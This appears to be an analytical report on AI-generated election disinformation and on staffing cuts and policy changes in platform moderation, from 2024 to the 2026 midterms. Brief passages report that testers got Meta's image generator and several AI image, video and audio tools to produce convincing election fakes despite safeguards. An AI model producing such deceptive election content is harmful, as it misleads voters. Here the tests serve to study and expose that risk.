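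Other deepfakes also reached their audiences through prominent people. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, showed a rally a video that falsely linked a rival to a militant group. Donald Trump posted AI images suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, along with two real photographs of a fan who did. In 2023 Free Press had asked platforms to hold politicians and other "VIP" accounts to the same standards as everyone else, which would have mattered more in these cases than the extra staff it also requested.

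### Whether smaller teams missed more

To test this link, researchers would need to know what share of deceptive posts each platform caught before and after its cuts, which no company has published. Meta said that it removed about 20 covert influence operations in 2024 and that its existing policies and processes had "proved sufficient" against AI content. Meta was assessing its own work, and it could count only the operations it found. It also said that Russian operations had posted fake videos about the US election on X and Telegram. If they posted more freely there than on Facebook, X's deeper cuts may be part of the reason, but Meta was talking about competitors and gave no comparison.

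The most serious case of 2024 was in Romania, where the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election late that year. Authorities investigated whether fake accounts or poor enforcement of the rules on TikTok had helped him, and the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Just Security reports that the court cited extensive use of AI. TikTok said it had not retreated from safety work, but if the suspicions were right, its reported 40,000 trust-and-safety staff did not prevent a coordinated campaign.

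### Effects on votes and on trust

There is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. The Brennan Center accepts this but still thinks the danger is "far from overstated". The usual counterexample is Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread in which the leading pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the election, and he then lost to a pro-Russian rival. But Simon and Altay cite research arguing that distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia explain both why the recording spread and why the rival won.

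Simon and Altay also doubt that any single kind of message moves many votes. In one experiment, about 1.7 million voters whom campaigners considered persuadable saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effects on their behaviour. False content is even less likely to change votes, because the people who consume most of it tend to seek it out and already agree with it. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content might have more influence where voters have little other information.

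The evidence of harm to trust is somewhat stronger. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* cites research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people feel about a candidate. Politicians also used the existence of deepfakes to deny real evidence. Trump falsely said that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Harris rally. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum.

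The warnings may themselves have done some harm by making people worry. In a US survey, four in five people were worried about AI's role in election misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI worried more. This doesn't establish that the coverage caused the worry, since worried people may also read more about AI. But if it did, more moderators would not have helped, because the articles were legitimate news.

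### Why the flood did not come

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the threat was overstated from the start. They argue that demand limits misinformation, and extra supply only competes for the same audience. They add that this may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where voters already have plenty of partisan material. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues found another reason in *Generative Propaganda* (2025), for which they interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials and, in India, political consultants and influencers. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and they mostly wanted to persuade people rather than fool them.

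Others credit the defences. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, told Tuquero that bans, deepfake detection and public-awareness campaigns "all mattered". Sixteen US states had passed laws on AI in elections. In the month before the US vote, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates and President Biden, though many of these may have been jokes or repeated attempts by the same person. Despite the safeguards, PolitiFact had no trouble getting Meta's tool to make pictures that supported the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Ohio.

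These defences could have reduced the supply of deepfakes. Moderation is a less convincing explanation for why AI made up so little of the misinformation that fact-checkers found. Clegg said Meta's enforcement was "agnostic about the origin of the content". If so, good moderation would have removed deepfakes and fakes made without AI alike, and AI's share of what remained would have stayed about the same. False claims about vote counting, postal ballots and voting machines still spread widely in the United States, mostly as ordinary text and old images. Safety staff were supposed to deal with those too, so the lack of widespread AI misinformation does not show that the platforms had enough staff.

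The databases may also have missed a great deal. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's list may have many gaps, though a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which began in September 2023, had only 133 entries. More seriously, such lists depend on someone noticing the AI, which is far easier with a fake video of a president than with a written post. Daepp and colleagues heard in interviews that propagandists used AI to translate messages and to reword the same message many times so that the copies seemed to come from different people, but interviews can't establish how often this happened. US intelligence agencies said in September 2024 that AI was helping foreign operations work faster and better but had not "revolutionized" them.

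The layoffs could have mattered most for disinformation reworded by AI. Software that searches for common patterns, as X's does, would struggle to catch a voting hoax that AI had rewritten a thousand times. Investigators would have to find the accounts behind it, and engineers would have to adjust the software. Twitter had cut engineers more deeply than any other group of safety staff. The 2024 counts provide little evidence about this risk either way.

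Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, polls or measures of voter engagement would have shown something odd, even without good data on the posts themselves. They think the evidence rules out strong effects on elections but leaves room for subtle ones. Research has been slow to look for these. As late as November 2026, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* noted that most earlier studies had focused on deceptive deepfakes and voter trust, and had not established how candidates might be using AI to produce campaign material in bulk.

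## What changed in moderation after the cuts, up to the 2026 midterms

Catch rates from before and after the cuts are not available, so the closest substitute is the figures X gave eSafety, the Australian regulator, on hate speech complaints. The figures do not cover election falsehoods, but they probably reflect X's moderation more generally, because X said none of its staff worked only on hate speech.

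| | 24 January – 27 October 2022 | 28 October 2022 – 31 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median response to a report about a post | 10 hours | 12 hours |
| Median response to a report about a direct message | 16 hours | 28 hours |
| Reports of hateful conduct in Australia | about 865,000 | about 830,000 |
| Australian reports that X upheld | about 7,400 (0.86%) | about 6,200 (0.75%) |

The wait grew by 20% for posts and by 75% for direct messages. X had no software to detect hate in direct messages, so it depended on users to report hateful ones. Over the 16 months, it identified only 18 hateful messages.

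Part of the delay may have come from a heavier workload. The second period was two months shorter, so Australians were filing about 23% more reports a day, while X had about 13% fewer moderators worldwide. eSafety saw no significant difference in X's decisions on reports before and after the takeover, which makes sense if mostly the same contractors were still handling them. But X may have rejected valid complaints in both periods, and the figures exclude anything that nobody reported.

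### Hate speech and bots on X

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) examined posts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. The researchers collected English-language posts containing terms from a list of slurs, sampling five minutes' worth at five random times each day. Many such posts are harmless, so the researchers ran them through Perspective, a Google tool that scores how toxic a text is, and kept only those that scored at least 0.7 out of 1 and were not sexually explicit. In hand checks of 100 posts, 44 were clearly harmful before this filtering and 91 after it. Most of the remaining mistakes were pornography, posts that condemned a slur, or posts by people using one about themselves. For comparison, the researchers also collected posts containing the common words "thing", "any" or "tell".

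Hate posts rose by about 50% after the takeover, from an estimated 2,179 a week to 3,246, while posts in the comparison sample rose by 8%. The biggest spike came in April 2023, during a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement with a transgender woman. Without the peak week, the increase was still 44%. Transphobic posts more than tripled from a low base, and racist posts rose by 42%.

The paper's abstract describes a doubling of likes on hate posts, but its results show a rise of 70%, from 4,158 a week to 7,066. Nothing in the results supports the doubling, so 70% is the figure to use. Most of that rise came from an increase in the number of hate posts, since the average number of likes per hate post rose by only 13%. Likes on ordinary posts rose by much less than 70%, though the paper is inconsistent about the amount. It gives 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly totals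 imply about 32%.

X's stated policy was to limit the reach of hateful posts instead of always removing them, and it told eSafety that posts it labelled hateful got 81% less reach. That may be true of the labelled posts, but X was probably not limiting the reach of most hateful posts, because the average one was getting slightly more likes than before, and likes tend to rise with views.

Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots". The researchers looked for inauthentic accounts in three ways, by finding users who posted the same hashtags in the same order, reposted unusually similar material, or were active at nearly the same times. Each method found roughly 4,000 accounts out of 3.1 million, and none showed a significant change in how much those accounts posted. A separate check found that randomly chosen accounts looked more bot-like after the purchase, but it compared only 100 accounts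 from each period. The three methods are crude (one flagged the official account of the National Basketball Association) and catch only the more obvious networks. The researchers found no sign of the fall Musk had promised, and no clear surge either, despite the deep cut to X's safety engineers.

Hickey and colleagues say they can't establish the cause of the rise in hate speech on X, so it can't be firmly attributed to the layoffs. The rise began just before Musk bought the company, when the safety staff were still in their jobs. Users may have expected looser moderation and started early. Several other things changed at almost the same time as the staffing. X let banned users back, including 6,103 accounts in Australia, 194 of which it had suspended for hateful conduct, and it gave the reinstated accounts no extra scrutiny. In April 2023 it deleted protections for transgender people from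 its rules. Some users left for rival platforms, and the 2022 midterms probably led to more hostile posts.

Comparing languages or countries in which X cut moderators by different amounts might separate these causes. Hickey and colleagues studied only English, and X cut off their access to its data during their study. For 2023 they had one five-minute comparison sample a day instead of five, and they had to leave December 2022 out of the comparison.

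### What Facebook's emergency measures did in 2020

Facebook tightened its moderation sharply around the 2020 US presidential election and then relaxed it, which gives some idea of how much a platform can limit misinformation when it tries hard. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) traced about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. Daily views of widely shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false fell from about 50 million in July to almost none just before election day. They rose again as Facebook withdrew its emergency measures, including a "virality circuit breaker" to slow fast-spreading misinformation.

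The timing does not fit perfectly, because views were already falling before the main emergency measures began in October, and they jumped the day after the election, while the measures were still in force. Meta refused to give the academic authors a fuller account of what it had changed. "We can't really say which one of them mattered," David Lazer told Northeastern Global News, but he thought it unlikely that misinformation would have dropped to near zero before an election by itself. That seems right, since interest in politics was not fading in October 2020.

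The effect on misinformation as a whole was probably smaller. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the share of news-link views on Facebook going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. They counted everything from outlets with poor ratings for accuracy, whereas the near-zero figure covers only widely shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false.

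Under its ordinary rules, Facebook reduced the reach of a Page (the kind of account that companies and celebrities use) after two false ratings in 90 days, and the reach of a Group after three, but it had no such rule for individual users. Individual users started 89% of the roughly 114,000 widely shared posts that fact-checkers rated false, and fewer than 1% of users were responsible for most of this material. More moderators would not have closed this gap unless Facebook had also changed its rules.

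*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Meta and outside academics, tested whether reducing people's exposure to such sources changes their views. For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers removed posts by repeat offenders from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70%, but the volunteers' political attitudes and beliefs did not measurably change, even among those who had previously seen the most posts from them.

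The reduction came from the experiment. *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, Christopher's November 2026 report in the Los Angeles Times, gives it as 72% and wrongly attributes it to Meta's stricter moderation before the election. The volunteers in the comparison group were also using Facebook with emergency measures in place, so the study tested the effect of extra cleaning on feeds that Meta had already partly cleaned.

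The experiment removed only about three of the roughly 250 posts a user viewed each day, because untrustworthy sources supplied just 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). But for the most exposed 2.5% of users, these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from Pages and Groups. Fact-checkers had to catch a source twice before it counted as untrustworthy, so the true amount of misinformation was higher. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, though the lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text.

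The result counts against the assumption that weaker moderation quickly changes political opinions. It is less relevant to false information about how to vote, because someone who believes the hoax about voting by text message can lose their vote without changing their political opinions.

### Meta loosens its rules

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and use less automated enforcement. These were policy changes, not layoffs. Mark Zuckerberg said the trade-off was that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also wrongly remove fewer innocent people's posts.

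Meta ended fact-checking in the United States in April 2025 but kept it in other countries. Its partners had always published few fact-checks, with about 300 in the United States in January 2020, but software then looked for matching posts and labelled about 180 million pieces of content that year. Facebook also used the ratings to decide which Pages and Groups to penalise as repeat offenders. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that without the ratings, the intervention they tested "is no longer possible" in the United States and exposure to falsehoods could rise considerably.

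Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system X already used, in which users write and rate corrections that appear beside a post. Notes reduce resharing once they appear, but usually arrive after a post has gone viral, according to the University of Technology Sydney. A note also doesn't lead Meta to reduce the post's reach, whereas a fact-checker's rating could. In March 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation, judged the notes an inadequate substitute for fact-checkers.

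YouTube loosened its enforcement as well. In 2025 it encouraged moderators to leave up some videos in which as much as half of the content broke its rules, up from a quarter. Christopher quotes Olivier Bergeron-Boutin as saying that a platform can catch more hateful speech only by taking down more unobjectionable posts, and that "there's no right answer" about where to stop. But the tradeoff depends partly on how good the platform's moderators and software are, because better ones miss less hateful speech and remove fewer unobjectionable posts by mistake.

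### AI takes over more of the work

Meta also planned to use AI to review changes to its own products. NPR reported in May 2025 that, according to internal documents, up to 90% of Meta's privacy and integrity risk assessments could be automated (letter to Zuckerberg released by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, 2026). Human reviewers had previously considered, for example, whether a new sharing feature would help falsehoods spread. Current and former employees doubted that AI could make such judgements well.

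In the summer of 2026, Meta launched an AI tool that could make deepfakes of users without their consent, and soon withdrew it, according to Graham (2026) in *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards*. A responsible-AI reviewer might well have objected to it. It is not public whether a person or a machine approved the tool, so its launch can't be counted as a failure of automated review.

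For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, held six-hour workshops with 43 experts in fields such as election integrity, scams and child safety. The experts thought that generative AI would first help attackers outpace existing defences and later give defenders much better ones. They hoped to use it to find harmful posts, investigate networks and spare moderators some of the most distressing material. If they are right about the order, a platform that cuts its specialists early will lack them while attackers have the advantage. These are forecasts, and the workshops did not measure how well any system performs.

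### The 2026 midterms

Lawmakers repeated many of their warnings from 2023, but addressed more of them to the makers of AI tools. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and asked them to act against deepfakes. According to MeriTalk, he accepted that Russian media manipulation had made no noticeable difference to the 2024 results, but said that AI had improved enormously since then. In May a Republican and a Democrat in the House gave seven AI companies 30 days to explain how they would keep inaccurate election information from voters, MeriTalk also reported.

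In August, Representative Kevin Mullin and 18 colleagues asked Meta how many people it had working on US elections in 2026 compared with 2020 and 2024, and whether election officials still had a dedicated channel for reporting false claims about voting. In October, four senior Democrats urged technology companies to "enhance—not reduce" their election security efforts, according to Targeted News Service.

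Mullin and his colleagues pointed to deepfakes already in circulation. One was an advertisement with a lifelike fake of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, speaking to the camera. Another was "Emily Hart", an AI-generated conservative influencer invented by a medical student in India. The account drew millions of views before Instagram removed it for fraudulent activity. Its creator apparently wanted money, but an election-integrity team looking for hidden foreign accounts might have taken an interest in it much sooner.

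The Brennan Center tested AI tools between February and August, and some of them again in October. One of the researchers reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) that all six chatbots in the text test refused to endorse false claims about rigged machines and mass fraud, even under pressure, though they made some factual mistakes. Every image, video and audio tool the Center tried produced convincing fakes, and most chatbots could not recognise that the fakes were AI-generated, sometimes even when they had made them. By October, Google's and Meta's tools had become more permissive in some respects, while ChatGPT was answering requests for fake election scenes with cartoons.

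These tests show what someone could make but don't measure how much of it voters saw. They suggest that a platform could not safely rely on a general-purpose chatbot to spot deepfakes, although specialised detection software may do better.

AI companies also do some investigative work that used to fall mainly to the platforms. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives using ChatGPT to write news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. The operatives had placed almost 100 of these stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, Ahmed writes. OpenAI was better placed than Facebook or X to find this operation because it could see the accounts producing the text, while a social media moderator would have had little reason to suspect an article on a real news site.

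The Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), a non-profit in Washington, studied replies on X to posts by ten candidates in close races and found that violent threats and wishes of harm had risen fivefold before the election. CCDH had earlier found that threats and hate against US politicians on Facebook quadrupled after Meta ended fact-checking. Meta replied that its public reports showed no increase in the prevalence of hateful conduct during 2025.

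CCDH and Meta could both be right. CCDH looked at posts aimed at politicians, and a steep rise in those might not show up in an average for all of Facebook. Meta also counted hateful conduct under its own rules, which it had relaxed in January 2025, so some posts that were once violations no longer counted. But political anger tends to grow before any election, so CCDH would need a comparable figure from a campaign before the cuts to link the fivefold rise on X to weaker moderation.

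After the Democrats' victory in November, Christopher found Facebook posts that called for civil war and for violence against Muslims, including one that hinted at the death of Michigan's senator-elect. He reports that low-quality AI content had helped such rhetoric spread, but does not say how much of it was AI-generated. Magdalena Wojcieszak, who co-authored the 2020 experiment, told him that problematic content on Facebook and Instagram had increased since Meta relaxed its policies. She did not expect the election result to make the companies moderate more strictly, and thought only regulation with penalties would.
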